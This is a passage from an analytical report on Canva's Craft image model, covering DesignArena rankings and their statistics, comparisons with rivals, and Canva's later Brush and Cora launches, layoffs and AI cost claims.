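A tenfold gain in speed does not necessarily make an image ten times cheaper, which is the saving Canva needs for its free tier. Distillation should lower the cost because the model does less computing. But Canva could also shorten the wait by splitting each image across several chips, which might not save money. Conversely, if the engine handles many users' plans in the same read of the model, each plan costs less even though nobody gets an image sooner.

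## How good Craft is: rankings and Canva's own tests

Most of the public evidence on Craft's quality comes from DesignArena, a site where people vote for the better of several AI-generated images without knowing which models made them. Craft did very well there at launch, especially with portraits and landscapes. There is much less evidence about how well it handles text and layout, which Canva built it for.

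### How DesignArena turns votes into ratings

The start-up Arcada Labs runs the site, according to Y Combinator's *Design Arena*. Sacra's *Design Arena* puts the site's audience at about 5.3 million users in August 2026. Users, who don't need any design training, vote in return for free access to expensive AI models. In a 2025 launch post, *Launch HN*, team member grace77 promised "real users from around the world" and warned that visitors might have to pass a captcha meant to block bots.

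The users also write the prompts. According to DesignArena's *Methodology*, the site picks four models at random and gives them all the same prompt. The user chooses between images A and B, then between C and D. The user then compares the two winners with each other, and the two losers with each other. If A beats B and then C, while B and C both beat D, then A is first and D is last. A fifth vote, between B and C, decides second and third place.

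This format makes a simple win percentage misleading. A strong model often reaches the winners' match, where it faces another strong model, so it loses more often than it would against random opponents. DesignArena corrects for this with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model a strength. If two models have strengths *a* and *b*, the first is expected to win *a* / (*a* + *b*) of their battles.

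A program starts with rough strengths and adjusts them in rounds until they fit the votes. In each round, it calculates 1 / (the model's strength + its opponent's strength) for every battle the model fought and adds up the results. The model's new strength is its number of wins divided by that total. For example, a model with a strength of 1 should win a quarter of its battles against an opponent with a strength of 3. If it has actually won five out of ten, the program raises its strength to 5 / (10 × 1/4) = 2. If the opponent stays at 3, further rounds bring the model closer to 3, the strength at which it should win five out of ten.

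DesignArena then converts each strength to a rating, which is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength. This gives the same scale as the Elo ratings used in chess. For models with ratings *Ra* and *Rb*, the first model's expected win rate is

1 / (1 + 10^((*Rb* − *Ra*)/400)).

| Lead in rating points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 40 | 56% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |

With a 40-point lead, a model is clearly better on average, but voters still prefer its rival's picture 44 times in 100.

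Ratings for new models are less reliable. DesignArena typically treats a rating as preliminary until the model has about 200 comparisons. Even then, the margin of error against evenly matched opponents is about 7 percentage points either way, or nearly 50 rating points. Uneven numbers of votes can also make rankings less accurate. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes research that built rankings from part of two collections of votes and checked them against the rest. The Bradley-Terry method was accurate only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a system from e-sports, worked better with uneven numbers.

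DesignArena also has a conflict of interest. Sacra estimates that the site was earning $60 million a year by July 2026, mostly from AI laboratories whose models it ranks. Blind voting makes it hard for a laboratory to buy votes directly, but the site also sells data on people's preferences, which a laboratory could use to train a model towards these voters' tastes. Canva does not appear to have said whether it is a customer.

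### Craft's results at launch

송 lists the ranks that Canva announced:

| DesignArena category | Craft's rank |
|---|---|
| All images | 4th |
| People and portraits | 1st of 87 models |
| Landscapes and nature | 1st of 85 models |
| Abstract images and patterns | 2nd |
| Products | 4th |

Open Magazine, which 송 cites, advised readers to treat these ranks as the company's claims, not a universal measure of ability. Canva is unlikely to have invented them, because anyone can check the leaderboard. A better reason for caution is that a rank doesn't show the size of a lead. First place in portraits could mean a lead of 2 points or 60, and the accounts of the launch don't give Craft's ratings. Each category also has fewer votes than the overall image ranking, so its order is less certain.

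DesignArena has separate rankings for graphic design, logos and image editing, according to Aigazine's *Google and OpenAI lead AI image race with 60 models ranked*. The results Canva announced do not include the graphic design ranking, which is an odd omission for a model that makes posters and menus. Craft may have been too new to have enough votes there, or Canva may have chosen the rankings where Craft did best. Craft probably couldn't compete in the image editing ranking because it launched without support for reference images.

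### The "second laboratory" claim

Canva also calls Canva Research "the world's second most advanced lab for image generation", behind OpenAI, as quoted in TechRadar's *Canva Craft vs ChatGPT*. Craft ranked fourth among models, so Canva probably ranked each lab by its best model, and the three models above Craft were probably all OpenAI's. DesignArena's published method covers only the ratings of individual models, so it doesn't confirm this.

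OpenAI did have three strong models: GPT Image 2, released in the spring, and two versions of GPT-Image-2.5, Sunburst and Flare, released in September. They also did well on Arena, a rival voting site that grew out of Chatbot Arena. In its commercial design ranking of 21 November, Arena (2026) placed them first, third and fourth. Second place went to a version of GPT-Image-2.6, which OpenAI released after Craft. Without that newer model, the three would have held the top three places, as Canva's claim requires.

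The claim is therefore probably accurate for one leaderboard at the time of the launch. "Most advanced" is still a stretch, because DesignArena measures which pictures people like and not how good a laboratory's research is. Second place also depends heavily on the site and the month:

- In an earlier DesignArena ranking, which Aigazine describes, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image was first for images and logos.
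- In about June 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* had OpenAI first with 1,339 points. The best model from another developer was HiDream-O1-Image-1.5, with 1,265, just ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2.
- On Arena in November, Microsoft had the best model from outside OpenAI.

Craft has probably slipped from fourth place since October, because OpenAI's two GPT-Image-2.6 models entered Arena's top six. Canva does not appear to have announced a newer rank. If Canva does rank laboratories by their best model, it could remain the second-ranked laboratory even if new OpenAI models pushed Craft down to sixth. It would lose that position if Microsoft or Google released a single model that ranked above Craft.

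### Scores of rival models

Arena's scores show how far apart the main competitors were a month after Craft's release. The last column lists the win rates the formula gives for the commercial design scores, assuming Arena uses the same 400-point scale.

| Company | Model | Commercial design, 21 November | Art, 29 November | Expected win rate against OpenAI's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | 1,420 | 1,422 | – |
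| Microsoft | MAI-Image-2.7 | 1,378 | 1,376 | 44% |
| xAI | Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | 1,326 | 1,331 | 37% |
| Google | Nano Banana 2.1 | 1,318 | 1,274 | 36% |
| Meta | Muse Image | 1,256 | 1,253 | 28% |
| ByteDance | Seedream 5.5 | 1,256 or lower | 1,307 | 28% or lower |

Craft is not in the top 15 of either ranking, most likely because Arena had not rated it. Arena lists every ranked model for which it lacks enough cost data, and Craft is not on that list. Canva does not appear to have published a price, so Craft would probably be on the list if Arena had ranked it.

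If the two sites' voters agreed, a model just behind OpenAI's three October models would score between 1,330 and 1,380 for commercial design. The lower figure is roughly the score of MAI-Image-2.6, and I use it because Microsoft's newer model may have come out after Craft. As a rough guess, that would put Craft ahead of Google, Meta and ByteDance. But a model's ranking can differ even between categories on the same site. Seedream 5.5 is ninth in Arena's art ranking and outside the top 15 for commercial design.

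Arena ranks Lucid Origin, the image model Canva was promoting in April, 80th of 87 for commercial design and 77th of 88 for art. Craft is almost certainly a huge improvement on Lucid Origin, even if it would do somewhat worse on Arena than on DesignArena. Lucid Origin's low ranking helps explain why Canva was still relying on outside models in the summer.

Planning alone doesn't explain the improvement. GLM-Image, Z.ai's two-stage system, also plans its pictures, but people don't like them much, and it came 75th for commercial design. It is older than Craft, so the comparison is hardly a fair test of the two-stage method.

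Arena's median cost per image is 4 cents for GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, 2 cents for GPT-Image-2.6 Flare, which scores 1,370, and about 1 cent for Muse Image. Renting an excellent model at 2 cents an image would halve the bill in the earlier example of Canva's free users. Craft therefore has to be both good and very cheap to run before it clearly beats renting.

### Why a design model led in portraits and landscapes

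Canva promotes Craft for posters and menus, but Craft's two first places were for pictures that usually contain no text. This may be partly because of how people vote. Someone comparing two pictures of mountain lakes has little to check in either, and mostly chooses the more attractive one. Canva had trained Craft with feedback from professional designers, who presumably preferred attractive pictures too.

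The planning stage could also help with portraits and landscapes, which need good composition even though they don't involve headlines. A portrait depends on where the face is, how much of the frame it fills and what is behind it. A landscape can look dull if the horizon cuts it in half. Canva's templates could have taught the model something about composition, and its training data probably included photographs as well.

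The competition may matter just as much. GPT Image 2 did particularly well with text in Everypixel's tests, but that skill doesn't help with portraits, so other models have a better chance there. If OpenAI's models did hold the top three places overall, Craft beat all of them at portraits and landscapes but lost to them across all images. It must then have done relatively worse at some other kinds of picture, which could easily include those with a lot of text. Its fourth place in products fits this explanation, because bottles and boxes have labels. The announced ranks aren't detailed enough to confirm this, but they don't support the idea that layout and text are Craft's greatest strengths.

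### Canva's own comparisons

Canva's internal test used judges with more expertise. Designers and researchers compared Craft with leading models across more than 25,000 pairs of images. Canva does not appear to have named those models or published how often Craft won, and without a win rate, the number of comparisons doesn't show how well Craft did.

The precision of Canva's 25,000 comparisons depends on how it divided them. If it compared the finished model with five rivals, each rival would get 5,000 pairs, and the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points. But developers usually test many versions of a model. If Canva tested ten versions against five rivals on five kinds of design, each combination would get 100 pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points. A hundred pairs are enough to show a big weakness but too few to tell two good models apart.

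A large sample doesn't remove bias. If the judges worked for Canva, they may have recognised Craft's style even without labels. The choice of prompts can also introduce bias, since a company naturally tests the tasks it has been working on. These problems are less serious if Canva used the test to find faults, because a biased comparison can still reveal faults such as misaligned prices on a menu.

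As in training, designers can catch what automatic scores miss. A program may give a poster full marks for having the right words even if the headline is squashed against the edge. If a designer rejects that poster, it makes sense to overrule the program, because readers will notice the squashed headline too.

Outside tests with professional judges would be more convincing. Contra, a marketplace for freelancers, runs a comparison called Creative Arena that turns the results of real paid projects into prompts. Sacra says Contra's research arm also uses vetted creative professionals, who rate the images and explain their choices in writing. Developers learn much more from a comment such as "the date is hard to find" than from a lost vote.

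Canva could also learn a lot from its users. Sacra points out that design companies can see which results people publish, edit or throw away. The share of Craft images used in finished designs would be a good measure of their usefulness, though it would also depend on users' patience. Canva does not appear to have published this figure.

### Text, editing and hands-on tests

A DesignArena vote reflects everything a person notices about two images, so it is a poor test of text accuracy. Voters will usually see a mistake in a headline, but few will read every line of a menu. The following example compares two hypothetical models and assumes that each character has the same independent chance of being right.

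| Accuracy per character | Chance of a perfect 12-character headline | Chance of a perfect 400-character menu |
|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 94% | 13% |
| 99.95% | 99% | 82% |

The two models would look almost equally good at making posters with short headlines, but the second would be far more useful to a restaurant. A proper test would give each model the same long texts, count the wrong, missing and extra characters, and report the results by language. Canva does not appear to have published such a test.

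The votes are even weaker evidence about editing, because users choose between finished, flat images. Craft's score is the same whether Magic Layers splits its poster into neat, movable parts or separates a cup from its handle. A fair test of editing would ask people to change the date on a poster, replace the photograph and move the logo. It would record how long they took and what else changed by accident.

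Such a test should include ChatGPT, because its editing tools have improved. Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) found that users could type words and place them where they wanted, or sketch an object for the model to add. When Axios asked for an Olympics-themed logo, the first attempt was "a bit underwhelming". After a suggestion to put the sun behind a city skyline, ChatGPT produced a better one and applied it to a range of merchandise. Canva's advantage in editing may therefore be smaller than it was when changing an image meant writing another prompt, with uncertain results.

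TechRadar published a comparison of Craft and ChatGPT by Becca Caddy on 14 November. Caddy gave five image tests to the free versions of both, which are the versions most people would use, and thought Craft might be less powerful than ChatGPT but not far behind. Hands-on tests like this are good for finding obvious faults and showing what the tools are like to use, but they are too small to rank two good models. If the models were equally good and each prompt had a clear winner, one of them would still win at least four of the five prompts about 38 percent of the time.

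## October to December 2026: reception, restructuring and relaunch

### Reactions to Craft

Some of the press saw Craft mainly as a tool for design work. *Canva enters the AI image generation race with Craft* (Mirchandani, 2026) described Canva as "thinking beyond pretty pictures". Open Magazine, which 송 cites, gave a practical reason for this view: general image models can produce garbled text, misplaced objects and unwanted changes, any of which can make an advertisement unusable.

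That argument would have been stronger in 2023, before the leading general models improved so much. By October 2026, Craft's advantage depended at least as much on how easily users could edit its images in Canva.

송 also cites Startup Daily, which asked why people who can make an advert in a chatbot they already use would also pay for a design subscription. On this view, Craft is partly a defence, because Canva has so many existing customers to lose. Torres (2026) writes in *Canva Craft* that The Verge similarly set the model against those of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

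A good image model is only part of Canva's defence against ChatGPT. A gym owner who is happy with ChatGPT's poster has no reason to try Canva's, but may also need to make an Instagram story and an email header, then update the poster's price in February. Those jobs are easier in a design program. Some Canva users had gone to ChatGPT for better posters, and Craft mostly removes that reason to leave.

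Canva emphasised cost. Torres cites a TechCrunch report that the company promised better and more customisable results for less money, but notes that there were no prices or speed comparisons to support this. The cost argument holds if Craft is good enough that Canva rarely needs to pay for an outside image model, even if Craft isn't the best one.

There is little published reaction to Craft from designers or template creators, though they may well have discussed it on social media or in private groups. Creative Bloq's *Canva's mass layoffs are a warning sign for creative tech* describes the general mood in early November. Illustrators and graphic designers had watched businesses settle for AI-generated pictures, and many blamed Canva and Adobe for pushing AI tools so aggressively. Canva trained Craft on template creators' work, which gave them a further reason to care about it, but their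 views are even harder to find.

### Brush and the MCP server

On 29 October, a week after releasing Craft, Canva introduced Brush, a model for editing existing designs. Brush is a vision-language model, meaning it can interpret both images and text. According to 商傳媒's *Canva推Brush AI編輯模型 瞄準設計精準化與成本效益* (2026), it reads a design's content and structure, writes and runs a short program to change it, then inspects the result and selects its next step.

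For example, if a user asks for navy headings throughout a 20-slide presentation, Brush could write a program that finds every heading and changes its colour. The program would not alter the photographs. This works only if the headings are separate objects, so a flat image from Craft would need to go through Magic Layers first.

Canva says Brush is 69 percent faster than its previous design agent and costs 46 percent less per task. An edit that used to take ten seconds would now take about three if "69 percent faster" means 69 percent less time, or about six if it means 1.69 times the old speed.

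Canva Research, which had 160 people by then, built Brush by improving a leading open-source model through reinforcement learning, whereas Canva had trained Craft from scratch. 商傳媒 reports that the training used anonymised user data, which may concern people who thought Canva's AI learned only from templates. It isn't clear whether the data included users' designs or only records of how they edited them.

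Brush started as a beta for Pro subscribers. That limited the number of people who could run up costs, and all of them were already paying Canva.

In late November, Canva also opened a new version of its MCP infrastructure to everyone. Outside developers and AI agents can use it to add Canva's design, image and video tools to their own products, according to Webrazzi's *Canva, yapay zeka ajanları için MCP altyapısını genel kullanıma açtı* (2026). It is unclear whether the image tools include Craft. If they do, Canva kept one of its October promises within about five weeks.

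### The November restructuring

On 4 November, Perkins told staff that a restructuring would affect 1,271 people, or 22 percent of the company. Some would lose their jobs, while others would change roles or be asked to relocate, so the figure is an upper limit on job losses. Canva would not confirm the number of job losses to Information Age, according to *Canva cuts jobs in major restructure affecting 1,200 staff* (2026).

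The layoffs were Canva's first across the whole company. The Information's *Canva Lays Off Workers After AI Rollout Problems* calls them the first job cuts since Canva's founding, but according to Information Age, Canva had laid off most of its technical writers in 2025 and had reportedly cut more than 30 finance roles earlier in 2026.

*‘The hardest moment in our thirteen-year history’* (Stan, 2026) describes the main changes. Canva merged its product, growth and platform teams, combined narrow specialist jobs into broader ones and removed layers of management. It also made Sydney the main base for more of its product teams, although it has staff in 37 countries. From January 2027, most hybrid workers will have to spend two or three days a week in the office.

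Everyone who leaves will receive at least six months' salary, and can keep their laptop and apply for a US$10,000 grant to start a business. *Canva's AI reckoning is forcing Melanie Perkins to rethink the company* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports that Perkins earned praise on LinkedIn for these terms and for the candour of the note to staff.

Canva does not appear to have said whether the restructuring affected Canva Research. The laboratory made up less than 3 percent of the company's staff, so Canva could have made deep cuts elsewhere without affecting it.

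### Sprawl or AI costs?

Obrecht told Gordon that Canva restructured because of sprawl, not AI. Canva wanted to return to the "small, empowered teams" it had before the COVID pandemic. Perkins used the same phrase in the note to staff, but also wrote that growth had slowed for the first time in a decade and that "new technology" was changing what people expect from products. Information Age points out that the note did not directly mention generative AI.

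Others put much more weight on AI. Kaye (2026), in the Reuters report *Australia’s Canva unveils ‘anti-slop’ AI model, eyes return to growth and IPO*, attributes both the restructuring and the lower growth forecast to the jump in AI expenses. Hinchliffe says AI hurt Canva in two ways, because the company had to pay for AI features that users now demanded and because those users could also make their graphics with other companies' AI. Chan (2026), in *Canva 驚傳首次大裁員！生成式 AI 到底是幫手還是對手？*, a post on a Taiwanese site for IT workers, similarly argues that Canva's templates lost much of their appeal once people could get a complete poster by typing a sentence.

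Creative Bloq described Canva's and Adobe's AI tools as a "desperate fight for survival" that the two companies might lose. The mood had changed quickly since April, when Obrecht told Fortune that Canva had "fortunately avoided" the collapse in software companies' share prices.

Sprawl helps explain why Canva merged product teams and moved people to Sydney, since a company that only wanted to cover its AI costs would have little reason to do either. The timing is partly explained by AI costs. Companies often tolerate extra management layers while revenue is growing by 30 percent a year, but Canva's growth had just slowed. Obrecht told Kaye that high AI costs and poor quality had set growth back by about six months. If he was right, AI contributed at least indirectly to the job cuts, even if they weren't made to pay for computing.

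### Cora

Canva began rolling out a new AI agent, Cora, on 8 December. Cora is a single agent that works directly with the format behind Canva's editing tools, whereas Canva AI 2.0 had relied on more than a dozen specialised agents. Faisal reports in *Canva Launches Cora, an 'Anti-Slop' AI Agent* (2026) that Cora can browse the web, run code and work in the background. In a demonstration, it turned one product photo into a campaign of eight pieces, including a strategy document, a poster and an email.

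A single agent can keep such a campaign consistent more easily. Separate agents might use different blues in the poster and the email, or one might miss a change to the slogan. Using several agents also costs more, because each has to process the same instructions. According to 中财网's *Canva推出AI助手Cora 成本骤降90%应对增长放缓* (2026), Cora coordinates its tools better than the earlier agents and follows a company's brand rules more strictly.

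Cora also suggests human-made templates while the user types, and Canva pays the designer of a chosen template from its creator fund. Obrecht told Kaye that this made Canva "the anti-slop machine", where slop means low-quality AI-generated material. The approach should help template creators, because a prompt can now lead someone to their work instead of replacing it. It also reduces the need for Craft, since a café owner who chooses a menu template may need only one new picture, or none.

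Canva supports its anti-slop pitch by claiming that 92 percent of consumers can recognise AI-generated content. That is hard to believe, since the professionals in Everypixel's August test could barely tell real photographs from images made by GPT Image 2. If the figure comes from a survey that asked people whether they could recognise AI content, it measures their confidence more than their ability.

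### What went wrong with the April product

Obrecht admitted to Gordon that Canva had "probably jumped the gun" in April. Canva would probably have accepted the extra costs if the product had been excellent and heavily used. But usage was too low, and so were the "core funnel metrics", which track users from trying a product to paying for it. Too few free users started paying.

This is hard to reconcile with Kaye's report that usage tripled almost overnight after the April launch, though it seems likely that too few of those users came back or subscribed. Obrecht told Kaye that offering the April product to everyone would "hurt the business more than it would help the business". Some customers had already chosen rival products because of its faults.

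Cheaper images from Craft would have reduced Canva's losses on each free user in April, but the admission suggests they would not have made those users more likely to pay for a disappointing agent.

### Is Craft part of Cora?

Cora probably uses Craft, but the evidence is indirect. Faisal names Craft and Brush among the models Canva built during the eight-month rebuild that led to Cora. 中财网 says Cora runs on Canva's own models for generating images, editing designs and understanding editable designs, but doesn't name them. Kaye says only that Cora largely runs on Canva's own models.

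Craft is the obvious candidate for the image generation model, since it is much better than Lucid Origin. Canva could still use Lucid Origin for simple images if it is cheaper, or send difficult ones to an outside model. Obrecht said Canva would keep using frontier laboratories for the hardest tasks.

Canva does not appear to have credited Craft with any part of the saving it claims for Cora. Faisal reports a 46 percent reduction in cost per task for Brush but gives no cost figure for Craft. Much of the saving may have come from other changes, including the single agent, the rebuilt software for running models and the replacement of outside language models.

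### The claimed 90 percent saving

The reports describe the saving in slightly different ways:

| Reported by | Claimed saving | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon | More than 90% | Canva's cost of delivering AI, before and after |
| Kaye | At least 90% | Cora and the April product |
| Faisal | Up to 95% | The same tasks in Cora and the April product |
| 中财网 | 90% | Canva's own models and outside frontier models |

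If a task cost 20 cents in April, a 90 percent saving would cut that to 2 cents and a 95 percent saving to 1 cent, so the same budget would pay for twice as many tasks at 95 percent. "Up to" means that 95 percent is the best case, and Canva does not appear to have published an average or a list of the tasks it measured.

The timing suggests that Craft was not responsible for most of the saving. Perkins had already claimed a reduction of nearly 90 percent per task around the August forecast, before Canva released either Craft or Brush. If the saving rose from 89 to 91 percent after that, the cost of the 20-cent task fell only from 2.2 cents to 1.8. Canva may, however, have been using early versions of its new models by August.

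The saving also depends heavily on how often Cora uses outside models. If an outside model still costs 20 cents a task and Canva's own models cost 1 cent, sending 5 percent of tasks to the outside model brings the average to just under 2 cents, which matches the claimed 90 percent saving. Sending 10 percent raises the average to 2.9 cents and reduces the saving to about 85 percent. A small number of difficult requests could make up most of the remaining cost.

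Obrecht told Kaye that if each of Canva's roughly 250 million monthly users used a dollar's worth of AI a month, the monthly bill would be $250 million, most of it going to outside companies. Over a year that is $3 billion, or three-quarters of Canva's annual recurring revenue. A 90 percent saving would reduce the annual bill to $300 million. Canva could afford that, but it would need about 2.5 million new Pro subscribers to cover it.

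### New prices and the hope of growth

Cora is available to free and paid users. Obrecht told Gordon that the lower costs allow Canva to be "very generous" in its free and ordinary subscription plans. Canva is also adding more expensive plans for heavy AI users and one-off credit packs starting at $10. The packs suit someone who needs many designs for a single event, such as a wedding, and doesn't want another subscription.

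These prices address one of the problems from April, when heavy users could cost Canva far more than they paid. Faisal adds that Cora comes in Standard, Premium and Ultra tiers. It isn't clear whether these are subscription plans or levels of AI that use credits at different rates. Canva does not appear to have announced how many Craft images each plan includes.

Canva says that more than 80 million people have used its AI, and that AI users account for more than half of new subscriptions and are ten times more likely to upgrade from a free plan. The last figure may mostly reflect who uses the tools, rather than AI persuading people to pay. A shop owner who opens Canva every day is more likely both to try the AI and to subscribe than someone who makes one birthday card a year. Obrecht's own account of the April product also gives reason to doubt that AI persuades people to pay, since it attracted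 many free users but converted too few.

A better test would be to give Cora to some free users before others and compare how many in each group subscribe. 中财网 reports that users are publishing a larger share of their designs, which is a more encouraging sign because people rarely publish designs they dislike. But it gives no figure, and the increase would include designs made without Craft.

In *Canva unveils 'breakthrough' new AI assistant*, John (2026) asks whether Cora can turn the company around after a "profoundly difficult" year. Obrecht told Kaye that Canva needs faster growth before it can list its shares and that Cora will be the "catalyst", but he would not give a target date. In November 2025, according to Fortune, he had called a listing "probably imminent in the next couple of years".
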